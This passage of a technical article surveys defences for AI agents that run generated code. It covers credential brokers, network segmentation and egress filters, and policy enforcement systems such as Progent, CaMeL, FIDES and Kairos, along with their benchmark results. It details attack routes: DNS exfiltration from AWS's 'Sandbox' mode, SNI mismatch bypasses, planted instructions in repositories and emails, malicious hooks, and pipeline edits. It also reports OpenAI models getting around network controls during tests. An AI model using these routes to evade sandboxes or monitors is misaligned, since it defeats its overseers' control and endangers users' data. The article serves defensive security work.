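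The approval remained valid after Kennedy deleted the sandbox. The log recorded an allowed connection but not the key. A changed kit could add its own server to the list of permitted destinations, so the network rules might not have stopped the theft. By default, Docker stores keys for all of a developer's sandboxes, so one changed kit could steal a key that every other sandbox used.

The flaw was in versions 0.43.0 to 0.54. PCQuest lists 13 affected services, including OpenAI, GitHub and Google. Kennedy tested the flaw only with Anthropic, but all 13 share the faulty code. Nobody has reported a real attack. Kennedy rates the severity at 6.9 out of 10 and Docker rates it at 5.6 under the same scoring system, partly because they disagree about whether to count harm to the account behind the stolen key. The attack required the developer to approve the kit once and later run the changed version,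 as Docker notes in its description in Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026).

The microVM worked as designed, and the key never entered it. The mistake was treating approval of a service as approval of any address a kit gave for it. Version 0.55.0 makes the proxy enforce the approved addresses. NVIDIA describes a stricter design in its OpenShell sandbox, which pairs each permitted destination with the program allowed to contact it and blocks everything else.

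Even a correct broker protects only the secret, because a hostile script can still send requests through it. For example, Docker lets a program in the sandbox ask the host to sign something with an SSH key, which developers use to sign in to other machines, but the program can't read or copy the key. An attacker therefore loses access when the sandbox stops, but can act as the developer until then. If the billing agent's broker attached a credential for the whole invoice database, a hostile script could read all 480,000 invoices without seeing the credential.

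The broker therefore has to limit what each request can do, as well as where it goes. Sonrai Security recommends replacing direct cloud access with small functions that developers write in advance and the agent can call with a few values. The shop could offer a function that returns a single invoice. It would take the customer's identity from the login session and only the invoice number from the script, because a script that could specify the customer could retrieve any customer's invoices. In effect, this would put the shop's old invoice service back between the agent and the database. The model could still write any analysis code, but only reviewed code would hold the credential.

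Limiting generated code to a fixed set of functions suits work that follows a pattern. A coding agent that needs dozens of different operations on a repository would require a long list of functions, and its developers would be tempted to add a general one that runs any query. Generated code could again run any query the credentials allow.

### A small test of the remedies

Goel sorts the risks of cloud agents into six categories, which often occur together:

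| Category | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Capability–intent mismatch | The agent has more powerful tools than its job requires |
| Ambient authority leakage | Tools use credentials and access that happen to be in the environment |
| Indirect secret exposure | Secrets appear in logs, error messages or other side effects |
| State persistence and propagation | A harmful change to a file or setting affects later work |
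| Prompt injection and instruction override | Planted text redirects the agent |
| Composition and chaining | Steps that are safe separately cause harm together |

The last category includes credentials that the agent never holds. Many software teams use automated pipelines to build, test and release code. An agent in a well-isolated container may be allowed to start such a pipeline, which runs elsewhere with production credentials. If the agent can also edit the pipeline's scripts, generated code can use those credentials without leaving its sandbox.

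Goel tested four of the six categories. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and had separate tools for reading files, writing files, running commands, sending web requests and starting a pipeline. Goel ran each scenario ten times without a defence and ten times with one, for 80 runs in total. A run counted as unsafe if the agent went beyond its task, for example by reading a secret or sending one out.

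| Scenario | Defence | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands used where file tools were enough | Shorter list of tools | 40% → 0% | 70% → 60% | +36.4 s |
| Planted instructions in a repository | Content filter | 90% → 50% | 100% → 100% | +3,218.6 s |
| Secrets in environment variables | Secrets removed from the environment | 100% → 0% | 100% → 100% | +22.7 s |
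| Pipeline script that sends out secrets | Policy check on the script | 100% → 0% | 100% → 100% | −207.9 s |

The content filter was the least effective defence and by far the slowest. It added almost 54 minutes because the agent kept retrying when the filter removed material. Goel attributes the poor result to the difficulty of telling planted instructions from legitimate ones when both are part of the task. The policy check saved time because the agent made fewer exploratory tool calls.

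Ten runs are too few to establish how well any of these defences works. With no unsafe runs in ten, the true rate could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. The filter's apparent benefit could be luck, because even if it had no effect, the 14 unsafe runs out of 20 would split at least this favourably between the filtered and unfiltered groups about 7% of the time. The drop in completed tasks from 70% to 60% is a difference of one run. Goel presents the experiment as an illustration, using one model and invented scenarios, and does not claim that the rates apply to real deployments.

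The agent completed every task after Goel removed the secrets from its environment variables. The tasks had never needed those credentials, which had added risk without any benefit. The billing agent does need invoice data, though, and the experiment did not test delegated tokens or brokers, which would let it keep limited access.

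## The network that generated code can reach

Some of the shop's internal systems may not require a credential. A stock database or a monitoring page will often accept requests from any machine on the internal network, because its developers relied on the perimeter to keep strangers out. A hostile script in the billing agent's sandbox is already inside the perimeter, so it can use such systems without stealing a credential. The network also determines whether the script can send what it finds to an attacker. The shop therefore has to control traffic both to internal services and to the internet.

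### Sideways to internal services

The agent-building platform that IBM tested put no limits on its containers' outbound connections. In *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, Tuttle (2026) points out that code can scan internal networks and call the services it finds without escaping its microVM. The article promotes a firewall sold by Vercel, a cloud company that rents out sandboxes, but the point applies to any supplier's sandboxes.

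Segmentation divides the internal network into zones and restricts which zones can exchange traffic. If the billing agent's sandboxes have their own zone, and the only route out of it leads to the invoice service, a script can't contact the stock database, even though the database would answer. Segmentation is usually the easiest protection to add to an old service, because the service doesn't have to change.

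On AWS, operators can segment a network with security groups, whose rules control who may connect to the machines in them. Gebala (2026), in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, describes setting one up for an AgentCore code interpreter on a private network. The first three runs timed out because the group's rules didn't let members connect to each other. Gebala then allowed these connections on the port for encrypted web traffic. That was fine in a test network, but in the shop's network the same rule would let generated code connect to that port on every machine in the group. The shop should give the sandboxes a separate group.

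If the shop's refund service shares a zone with the invoice service, a script that can connect to one can connect to both. In an ordinary encrypted connection, only the server presents a certificate to prove its identity. With mutual authentication, the caller must present one too, so the refund service can refuse every caller except the refund desk's own program. This works only if the sandbox has its own identity, because if it shares a certificate with the agent's control loop, a service that accepts the loop will also accept a hostile script.

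According to Vercel's *Sandbox firewall*, the firewall can forward a request to a program that the customer controls and attach a signed token naming the sandbox, project and team that sent it. Generated code can't copy the token, because the firewall adds it after the request has left the microVM. The receiving program should check the signature, the expiry time and the address for which Vercel issued the token, or it might accept a token meant for another program.

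The invoice service has to accept requests from the sandbox, so authentication doesn't stop a script from requesting other customers' invoices. To prevent this, the service must authorise each request separately by checking which customer and task it is for, as zero trust requires. With all three controls in place, the script can't contact the stock database, the refund service rejects its requests, and the invoice service returns only the disputed invoice.

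### Outward to the internet

Default-deny egress control blocks every outside destination except those on a list. Many sandboxes, including Vercel's, instead allow unrestricted internet access by default. E2B's *Internet access* page describes the same default for its sandboxes.

An empty list of allowed sites can be ambiguous. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) describes a flaw in Anthropic's sandbox software, which did not properly enforce its network limits when that list was empty. An operator who wanted to block all traffic could have left the network open, though Anthropic has since fixed the flaw. Vercel blocks all outbound traffic when the policy is empty.

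What a filter can check depends on where it looks. An encrypted web request goes through four stages:

1. The script looks up the site's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which returns a numerical address.
2. The script connects to that address.
3. In its opening message, it states the site's name again, normally unencrypted, so that a server hosting many sites can present the right certificate.
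4. It sends the request itself, including the page it wants and any data, in encrypted form.

An address filter works at the second stage. It can handle any kind of traffic and suits internal systems with fixed addresses. It is less suited to websites, because many change addresses or share one with unrelated sites. It also has no effect on name lookups at the first stage. Vercel warns that a policy made up only of address ranges lets code look up any name, even if all the ranges are private.

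A DNS filter answers lookups only for approved names. A script can bypass it by connecting directly to an IP address. AWS's *Network architecture*, a sample design, acknowledges this gap in its own DNS filter. Operators therefore also need controls on the connection itself.

Vercel also checks the name at the third stage. Its firewall compares the name in the opening message with the approved list, then passes the connection on without decrypting it. But the script writes that message, and it can put a different name in the encrypted request. Some hosting companies serve many sites from the same machines. Many providers reject requests with mismatched names, but if one accepts the mismatch, the request reaches a site the operator never approved. Vercel advises customers concerned about this to approve narrow, single-purpose names whose machines host nothing else.

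A filter has to decrypt a request to check its contents. Cloudflare (2026) describes a system that creates a temporary certificate authority for each sandbox, makes the sandbox trust it, and keeps the private key outside. The filter can then stand in for the destination, read the request, and open its own encrypted connection to the real site. An operator can then allow one operation on a site and refuse the rest.

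Such rules are easy to get wrong. In Vercel's system, a rule that picks out certain requests, for example to attach a credential, still lets all other requests to that site through unless the operator adds a final rule that rejects them. Decryption also makes the filter a valuable target, because every password and file in the traffic passes through it. Vercel decrypts traffic only for sites whose rules require it.

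| Where the filter looks | What it sees in encrypted traffic | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Address | The numerical address and port | Another site at the same address, or data in a name lookup |
| Name lookup | The name the script asks about | A direct connection to a numerical address |
| Opening message | The name the script states | A request for a different site on the same machines |
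| Decrypted HTTP request | The full request | Harmful content in a request that fits the rules |

### What a closed network breaks

Blocking all outbound traffic would be simplest, but Tuttle says it makes many jobs impractical. An agent may need to copy a repository, install a package, call a model or upload its result.

Tuttle gives no figures for how many jobs would fail, but the *Readie* study gives a rough indication. In almost a third of its sessions, agents loaded new packages after their first step. If the network closes after setup, those later steps fail unless the packages are already on the machine. The true share of failures would be lower, because operators can put common packages in the image. The billing agent's sandbox may need no network at all, since its control loop can supply the invoice as a file and the image can include the usual data-analysis packages. A coding agent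 that works on unfamiliar projects is much harder to plan for.

Network access can also change during a job. Vercel lets operators replace a sandbox's policy while it runs, so a sandbox can download packages first and lose its connection before any generated code starts. Packages can run their own code during installation, so the shop should add the customer's files only after closing the network.

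How a filter refuses a connection also affects the agent. One of Gebala's early runs waited 60 seconds before failing because the network dropped its traffic without a reply. Vercel's firewall can instead return an immediate refusal for requests it decrypts, so the agent can try another approach or tell the user what it needs.

### How AgentCore's "Sandbox" mode leaked

AgentCore's code interpreter has three network modes. Public mode gives it full internet access. VPC mode connects it to the customer's virtual private cloud, a private network inside AWS. AWS originally advertised the third, Sandbox mode, as "complete isolation with no external access".

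Sandbox mode always allowed some network access. According to BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026), access to Amazon's storage service, S3, was a key customer requirement. Code has to look up S3's address before it can connect, so AWS left DNS lookups on. But they worked for any name on the internet, not just Amazon's.

A DNS lookup can carry data out even if every later connection fails. If the resolver, the server that handles lookups, has no stored answer, it forwards the query to a server run by the domain's owner. A script can therefore send stolen text to an attacker by putting it in a name under the attacker's domain and looking that name up. The attacker's answer returns by the same route and can contain instructions. Because a name holds only about 250 characters, this method is slow for copying a database but fast enough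 for stealing a password.

Two security companies reported the problem separately. BeyondTrust used DNS lookups to control an interpreter remotely and copy files from a test account's storage. Unit 42 found an address in the microVM for uploading logs to Amazon's storage and inferred that some route out must exist. It then used a DNS lookup to send a test message to its own server.

BeyondTrust reported the problem to AWS on 1 September 2025, and AWS reproduced it within three days. AWS deployed a fix on 1 November but told BeyondTrust on 17 November that it had withdrawn the fix "due to other factors". Unit 42 sent AWS its own report the same day. On 23 December, AWS decided to change the documentation instead of fixing the problem, although it rated the severity at 7.5 out of 10.

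AWS said publicly that the service was operating as expected and that lookups supported storage operations. In its revised documentation, AWS promised only "limited external network access" and stated that code could perform lookups. It recommended VPC mode to customers who needed complete isolation.

Storage does need DNS lookups, as AWS said, but only for Amazon's own domain names. The original promise also influenced what customers allowed inside the sandbox. Unit 42 says users often gave these interpreters powerful roles they would never have given one in Public mode. Changing the documentation did not help customers who had already set up their interpreters and did not reread it.

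BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026 and reports that AWS closed the route on 15 April. Gebala tested the service in AWS's Frankfurt region on 26 April. In Sandbox mode, lookups still worked only for Amazon's names, and of the services tested, only storage accepted connections. Gebala dates the fix to before 7 April, but the test result is consistent with both dates. AWS's *Resource management* now describes Sandbox mode as limited access to AWS services, with S3 for data, and no longer mentions lookups.

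VPC mode, which AWS had recommended, had the same weakness. Gebala's interpreter in this mode had no route to the internet but could still look up Google's address, because AWS's resolver resolves outside names for private networks by default. After Gebala added AWS's DNS firewall with a list that allowed only Amazon's names, the same lookup failed. Gebala did not set up a hostile server to receive data, so the test showed that the route was open but did not demonstrate a complete theft. AWS had recommended the DNS firewall to Unit 42 for this purpose, but a customer who only switched to VPC mode would still have been exposed.

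Customers can find such interpreters with AWS's automated check, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, which marks both Public and Sandbox modes as non-compliant. The check tests only the mode, so an interpreter in VPC mode passes with or without a DNS firewall.

### Approved destinations have connections of their own

Sandbox mode still allows access to a shared storage service, where an attacker can also rent space. Gebala notes that a script could in theory upload stolen data to an attacker's bucket if the interpreter's role permitted it. A filter that approves the whole storage service would not stop this. The operator has to restrict the role or, as Tuttle recommends, allow only one specific bucket.

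An approved server can also pass data elsewhere. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports that the security startup AIR found such a route out of Vercel Sandbox in October. AIR sent a specially made certificate to an approved server. While handling the certificate, that server sent a request containing the data to a second server, which an attacker could control. Vercel's filter did not block this because the sandbox itself connected only to the approved server.

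AIR found no sign that attackers had used the flaw but could not rule out that they had. Its co-founder Niv Hoffman said Vercel needed time to develop a patch. The second request starts on a machine outside the sandbox, so the filter never handles it. Vercel could try to block suspicious certificates, but it can't control what each approved server does with the data it receives.

Operators have more control over services they run themselves, such as a package mirror, which is an internal server that supplies copies of public software packages. Mirrors are a popular compromise for coding agents because they let the sandbox install software without its own internet connection. But the mirror usually has internet access, since it has to download new packages. If a script in the sandbox can make the mirror fetch an arbitrary address, the sandbox effectively has internet access too.

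Operators should protect a package mirror as carefully as a firewall. The mirror should download only from named package collections, and a separate firewall should enforce that list in case an attacker takes over the mirror. Sandboxes should be able to read packages but not upload files, or one sandbox could leave data or hostile code for another. Operators should also install the mirror's security updates promptly and keep as few credentials on it as possible. Both precautions also apply to the proxies that decrypt requests or attach credentials, since they too accept traffic from hostile code and have access that the sandbox lacks.

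### What OpenAI changed

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity tests got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI has since redesigned its research networks on the assumption that attackers or models may compromise any single job, service or machine.

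OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the new network controls:

- Research clusters can contact only a tightly controlled set of approved destinations, and OpenAI is limiting indirect routes through shared services, cloud infrastructure and private links.
- High-risk or untrusted jobs get no internet access, either directly or through another system. They can use only a cached internet-access service, and only if a specific workflow needs it.
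- Gateways and independent firewalls enforce these limits, and further controls are meant to stop a job or a compromised service from changing its own limits or opening a new route.
- High-risk code has two separate layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster.
- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that such code can still reach.

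The ban on indirect access is the most demanding of these measures because an operator has to trace what each permitted service can reach, then what those services can reach, and so on. If a sandbox can use a package mirror that can open any website, the sandbox violates the ban even though its own rules allow only one internal address. The second layer of isolation limits the damage if the operator misses a route or a sandbox's filter has a flaw, provided that the same mistake doesn't affect both layers.

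OpenAI says its wider response required substantial engineering work and delayed its research. In late August, some research jobs were slowly resuming under the new controls, while others still needed upgrades.

### Making the network the main enforcement point

Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* that the network is the natural place to control agents. A separate program on the network can apply its rules whatever the model outputs, unlike defences that rely on the model.

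One design puts a program called a sidecar next to each agent. The sidecar intercepts every message to another agent, tool or outside service, and it can allow the message, remove parts of it, refuse it or ask a person. Fixed rules, such as a list of permitted destinations, handle simple cases. A second component handles cases that depend on context, using the task, the data and what the user wanted. A central system that agents can't modify sends the rules to all the sidecars.

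The proposal draws on earlier network research. In a design called Ethane, a central controller set the policy for a whole network and simple switches enforced it. Other designs blocked communication until the sender obtained permission. Tran and colleagues would give an agent similar permissions for each task, specifying the destination, the type of data and the purpose.

They also address the end-to-end principle, a well-known argument against adding functions to networks. It holds that a function belongs in the endpoints (the programs at either end of a connection) when nothing else can perform it completely and correctly. Tran and colleagues reply that an agent can't reliably block its own leaks, because an attacker may be steering it. This is a convincing reason to put the control outside the agent, but it doesn't show that the network is the best place for it. The invoice service is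 also outside the agent, and it has much more information about invoices than a sidecar does.

The evidence for the proposal is indirect. Tran and colleagues cite the record of similar controls in ordinary networks and attacks that have defeated model-level defences, but they report no experiments with their own design. It is therefore unknown how many attacks the design would stop, how many legitimate tasks it would break and how much delay it would add.

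The main objection is that connection rules can't distinguish permitted requests that serve the user's purpose from those that don't. Suppose the billing agent is allowed to use the shop's email service. If it emails a customer someone else's invoice, that message has the same source, destination and format as one containing the right invoice. Tran and colleagues accept that connection rules alone can't stop an agent from sharing too much with an approved recipient, which is why their design includes the second component.

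That component would apply rules about which information is appropriate for which recipient. Medical details may be appropriate for a health app but not for a restaurant-booking service. Tran and colleagues suggest turning such rules into a fixed check on the sender, the recipient, the task and the data's labels. In the shop, each invoice would have a label naming its customer, and the sidecar would refuse to send it to anyone else.

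Generated code makes the labels hard to maintain. A script can copy figures from several invoices into a new file that has no label. The sidecar could treat any data leaving the sandbox as containing everything the script has read, but it would then also block a harmless total calculated from many customers' invoices.

The design also lets models make some of the contextual decisions, which brings back the uncertainty that Tran and colleagues criticise in other defences. They acknowledge that an attacker might get a harmful request approved by manipulating the context that the agent supplies. The shop could reduce this risk by sending the customer's identity and choice of invoice to the sidecar without going through the agent.

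## Checking actions and returned work before they take effect

Connection rules alone can't stop the billing agent from emailing an invoice to the wrong customer. For that, the shop needs an enforcement point, a component outside the model that allows, changes or refuses each action. In *Agentao*, Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) built an agent runtime on this principle, in which the model proposes an action and the program hosting the agent decides whether to carry it out. The hard part is writing rules that block an attacker's actions but allow the user's work.

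### Why a role is too coarse

Many organisations grant permissions by role. A coding assistant's role might let it read every repository, post comments and start releases because it needs each of these permissions for some job, though no single job needs them all. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there.

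Attribute-based access control decides each request separately, from the properties of that request. Suppose an employee asks the shop's coding agent to fix a bug that a customer reported on the website's public issue page. The policy allows a request only if:

- the person who gave the agent the task may open the repository;
- the repository is the one named in the task;
- the tool is one that bug fixes need (reading, editing, testing or commenting);
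- the data is no more sensitive than its destination may receive.

The sandbox may receive internal data but no passwords, and a public comment may contain only public data.

| Request | User | Repository | Tool | Sensitivity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the website's code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Read it for a contractor who has no access | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refused |
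| Read the payment system's code | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Release a new version of the website | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| Read a password stored with the code | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Quote an internal design note in a public comment | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |

The assistant's role would have allowed all six. The last refusal is harder to implement than the others because a comment is just text, and the enforcement point has to detect that some of it came from an internal note.

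### Rules that a model writes

Someone has to write different rules for tasks such as fixing a bug, issuing a refund or preparing a sales report. Zhang and colleagues argue that fixed, hand-written policies soon become inadequate for agents, because agents' plans change as they learn new facts. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the rules for each task. Each rule names one tool and sets conditions on its arguments, for example allowing Slack messages to only one recipient. An ordinary program then checks every tool call against the rules. It applies rules that forbid a call before rules that allow it, and blocks any call that no rule covers.

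In the study's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list asks the agent to summarize recent messages and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes a wider policy. One of those messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider, and a model that follows it may propose a wider policy for that too. Both proposals come from text the agent has read, so the source alone doesn't show which one to trust.

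Progent deals with this by comparing the old and new policies. If *A(P)* is the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows, an update *P′* is a narrowing when

*A(P′)* ⊆ *A(P)*.

Updates that only narrow the policy take effect automatically, and all others need approval. An SMT solver, which determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, checks each update by searching for a call that the updated policy *P′* allows and the current policy *P* does not. Planted text therefore can't widen the policy without approval. In the tests, only 6% of updates needed approval.

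Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, Slack, travel and banking tasks with instructions planted in the data. With GPT-4o, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent still completed about as many ordinary tasks. But the approver in that test accepted every expansion, so the solver's guarantee did not contribute to the result. Shi and colleagues chose this setting as the worst case, and the result mainly shows that the model wrote good policies. When they froze the first policy, which the model writes before it reads any outside text, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion.

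*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes writing such policies by hand, and that the model-written updates depend on prompt engineering. It recommends that a separate model, isolated from the agent, judge the updates. Progent also can't stop an attack that uses only permitted calls. For example, if the billing agent may email the customer, a rule about tools and arguments will allow misleading messages as well as honest ones.

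### Labels that follow the data

Course slides from UT Austin describe these attacks as pairing an untrusted source, such as an email or web page, with a dangerous sink, such as a shell or a cloud service. Information-flow control tracks data from source to sink. It labels data when the agent reads it, copies the labels to anything derived from it, and blocks actions that combine labels in forbidden ways.

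Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use two kinds of label. An integrity label records whether an outsider could have influenced the data, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. Anything derived from two pieces of data *x* and *y* is untrusted if either of them is, and its permitted readers are

readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*).

If the customer and the billing staff may read an invoice, and the billing staff and managers may read the notes on a complaint, then only the billing staff may read a summary of both.

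Two checks use these labels. The first allows the agent to take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced the decision, which stops planted text from triggering the action. The second allows the agent to send data only if every recipient is permitted to read it, which limits what an attacker can learn even if planted text did influence the agent.

Applying these checks directly to an ordinary agent prevents it from completing many tasks. The agent keeps everything in one context, so after it reads a single email from a stranger, all its later decisions count as untrusted. With the checks on, a basic GPT-4o agent's completion rate fell from 98.8% to 37.5% on AgentDojo's banking tasks and from 93.3% to 20.0% on its Slack tasks.

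Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, designed FIDES to keep untrusted text out of the main model's context. Suppose a user asks for a summary of three emails, sent to a colleague:

1. The agent fetches the emails. FIDES stores the untrusted parts as variables and shows the main model only their names.
2. The main model asks a second model to summarise the variables. This quarantined model has no tools, and FIDES stores its answer in another variable.
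3. The main model calls the messaging tool with the colleague's name from the user's request and the name of the summary variable. FIDES inserts the summary only when it makes the call.

A planted instruction can still corrupt the summary, but it can't change the recipient or add another action. Some tasks require the main model to learn something from the text, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. For these tasks, FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no. An attacker may flip that answer but can't fit a new instruction into it.

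After Costa and colleagues removed cases that the benchmark misjudged or the policy deliberately allowed, attacks succeeded 152 times against the basic agent and never against FIDES with its checks on. But FIDES completed far fewer tasks than the unprotected agent, averaging about 50% across the four groups of tasks compared with 84%. The basic agent with checks completed 42%. A stronger reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, used the variables better and completed more tasks. Some failures are intentional, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the first check forbids.

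### CaMeL and the plan made in advance

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, has the model plan the whole task before the agent reads any outside data. It builds on the dual-LLM pattern, a 2023 proposal by the software developer Simon Willison to separate the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its operation:

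1. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python.
2. CaMeL's own interpreter runs the plan line by line and calls the tools.
3. When the plan needs something from untrusted text, such as a name in an email, the interpreter asks a quarantined model that has no tools.
4. The interpreter attaches capabilities to every value, which here means a record of where the value came from and who may read it.
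5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs the operator's policies on the arguments and their capabilities.

The plan alone stops planted text from adding a step, but it doesn't stop an attacker from changing the data used in a legitimate step. If the user asks the agent to send a report to the address in some meeting notes, someone who can edit the notes can substitute another address. CaMeL's policy can then block the report from being sent because the new recipient isn't one of the report's permitted readers. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adds that the protection against new steps holds only if the quarantined model doesn't control which steps the agent takes.

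A plan can reveal a secret through its actions, even if it never sends the secret. If the agent emails a customer only when an account is overdue, anyone who can see whether the email arrives learns the account's status. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) shows that CaMeL's normal tracking misses such a leak when the plan skips a branch. One leaked bit is rarely serious, and CaMeL has a strict mode that also tracks which data influenced the plan's choices. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) similarly concludes that labels that follow only the data are not enough for every plan. Costa and colleagues accept the same limitation in FIDES, arguing that removing it completely would in effect ban any publicly visible action after the agent has read a secret.

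Protecting each agent separately can fail when one agent gives work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The user asked them to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack, but the database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. The first two agents treated the database text as untrusted and kept to their plans. The coordinating agent then included the summary in its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and added the email to its plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. Across their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and never with the fix. Agents completed fewer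 tasks with the fix, though the drop was smaller for stronger models.

Having the plan in advance allows checks that a call-by-call policy can't make. Nikolaou and colleagues translate the plan into a model of every path the agent could take, then verify rules such as "isolating a machine requires prior approval" before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, the checker returns that path and the planning model tries to repair the plan. The translation treats a loop as if it could run any number of times, so the checker sometimes rejects a safe plan.

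### Why scripts are harder to follow

All three systems rely on structured tool calls, in which a rule can test a separate argument, such as the recipient of a message. When an agent runs a shell command or a script, the argument is the program's text. A Progent rule could match patterns in that text, but it would then have the same problem as IBM's list of approved commands.

Labels don't work well for shell scripts either. CaMeL can track values because its own interpreter runs each step of a small language that leaves out constructs such as open-ended loops. A shell script starts other programs, which may compress a file or combine it with others, and these programs don't pass on labels. Treating the output as if it contained everything the script had read would block too much legitimate work, as with the labels on the shop's invoices.

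### Holding actions until their purpose is clear

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) puts the enforcement point at the edge of a microVM, and the agent inside needs no modification. The monitor receives the same file operations and network requests whether the agent uses a tool, a shell command or a script. It therefore covers everything that leaves the microVM, but it has less information about each action than a tool-level check would.

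One operation often doesn't reveal its purpose. In the study's example, an online guide tells an agent to add a hook to a repository, meaning a script that runs automatically when someone saves a version of the code. Honest projects use hooks all the time, so refusing this one might break a normal setup, but allowing it might plant an attack. Kairos can postpone the decision:

| Action in doubt | What Kairos does |
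|---|---|
| Changing a file in the project | Applies the change to a copy that only the agent can see |
| Sending a request that changes something elsewhere | Holds the request and gives the agent a stand-in reply |
| Fetching content that the agent needs | Decides before sending the request |

The agent continues and saves its work, which triggers the hook inside the microVM. The hook tries to send out a private key. Kairos blocks the request and, based on that evidence, discards the hook as well. Kairos must decide on every held action by the end of the task, or earlier if something that depends on it is about to leave the microVM. The prototype can hold only one group of related actions at a time, so when a new doubtful action arises, it must first decide on the earlier ones.

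The operator's policy is applied first. It refuses anything that an explicit rule forbids. It allows an action if the values that determine what the action does, such as the destination, came from a trusted source and the destination is permitted to receive the data. Everything else goes to a person or a second language model, which is given the user's task, the record of events and the origin of each value. The second model can't override a refusal. During ordinary AgentDojo tasks, the policy allowed 83% of actions without using the second model.

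Hempel and colleagues compared Kairos with other defences on AgentDojo, using GPT-4.1 as the agent. They also used AgentDyn, a set of open-ended tasks in which the agent discovers the necessary steps as it works, with GPT-4o as the agent. They took the AgentDyn figures for Progent and the unprotected agent from that benchmark's published results.

| Defence | Attack success, AgentDojo | Ordinary tasks completed, AgentDojo | Attack success, AgentDyn | Ordinary tasks completed, AgentDyn |
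|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 37.8% | 53.3% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 1.7% | 51.7% |

CaMeL was the most secure but completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as the unprotected agent. Nobody was available to approve the actions it blocked, so it would probably complete more with a real user. Hempel and colleagues left CaMeL out of the open-ended tasks because it fixes its plan at the start. When Kairos refused all doubtful actions instead of holding them, it completed only 42.7% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, and attacks succeeded about as often. The benefit of holding actions was therefore that Kairos completed more ordinary tasks.

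Kairos also adds little overhead. It added about 2 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to each request, and the second model raised token use by 17.7% on ordinary tasks. CaMeL's developers reported that it used about 2.8 times as many input tokens as an ordinary agent.

Kairos did less well in two situations. On open-ended tasks, the agent completed 37.1% of its work while under attack, compared with 55.5% without Kairos, because later steps often depended on held actions. When attackers rewrote their text in response to the defence, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. These attacks targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, so the second model treated the document's instructions as the user's.

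These benchmarks also provide little evidence of how well Kairos would judge the plainer file operations of a real script, where it should be most useful. They simulate tools in memory, so Hempel and colleagues replaced the microVM boundary with an adapter that turned each named tool call into an event. Kairos recognises a secret by matching its text, ignoring spaces and capitalisation. A script that encodes the secret first would get past that check, though a request to an unfamiliar destination would still need a separate decision.

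### Work that runs after the agent has finished

Kairos detected the planted hook because the hook ran while Kairos was monitoring. If a file first runs the next day, on a developer's laptop or in the company's build system, the monitor cannot observe that run.

A file in a sandbox has no authority until another program runs it, at which point it gains that program's access. *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, July 2026) reports on this type of weakness, in which a component on the host reads what a coding agent produced inside its sandbox. The weakness comes from wrongly assuming that isolating the agent also makes its output safe. A file usually gains the most access when a build pipeline runs it, because the pipeline holds the keys for publishing software. Goel's experiment showed that an agent with no credentials may be able to edit the pipeline's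 instructions.

The shop can limit this with three controls, which work best together. The first is to review the content of returned work. The reviewer compares the actual files, including those the usual screen hides, with the last approved version instead of relying on the agent's summary. The approval should cover exactly those files, so that any later edit needs a new one. Docker's credential broker didn't link approvals to exact contents in this way, and an old approval remained valid after the kit behind it had changed.

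Protected paths are files that the agent can't change without a named person's approval. They should include the pipeline's instructions, hooks, lists of required packages and the agent's settings. The server that stores the repository has to enforce the restriction, since generated code could alter a rule kept inside the sandbox. But protecting these files isn't enough, because a build also runs ordinary source code and tests, which a coding agent has to edit.

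The shop should therefore build and test proposed changes in a new sandbox that has no secrets and no route to internal systems. After the review, a separate job can sign and publish the result. That job should take its instructions from the approved version and handle the new software as data, without running it. This protects the publishing keys even if the reviewer misses hostile code, but customers would then receive that code with a valid signature.

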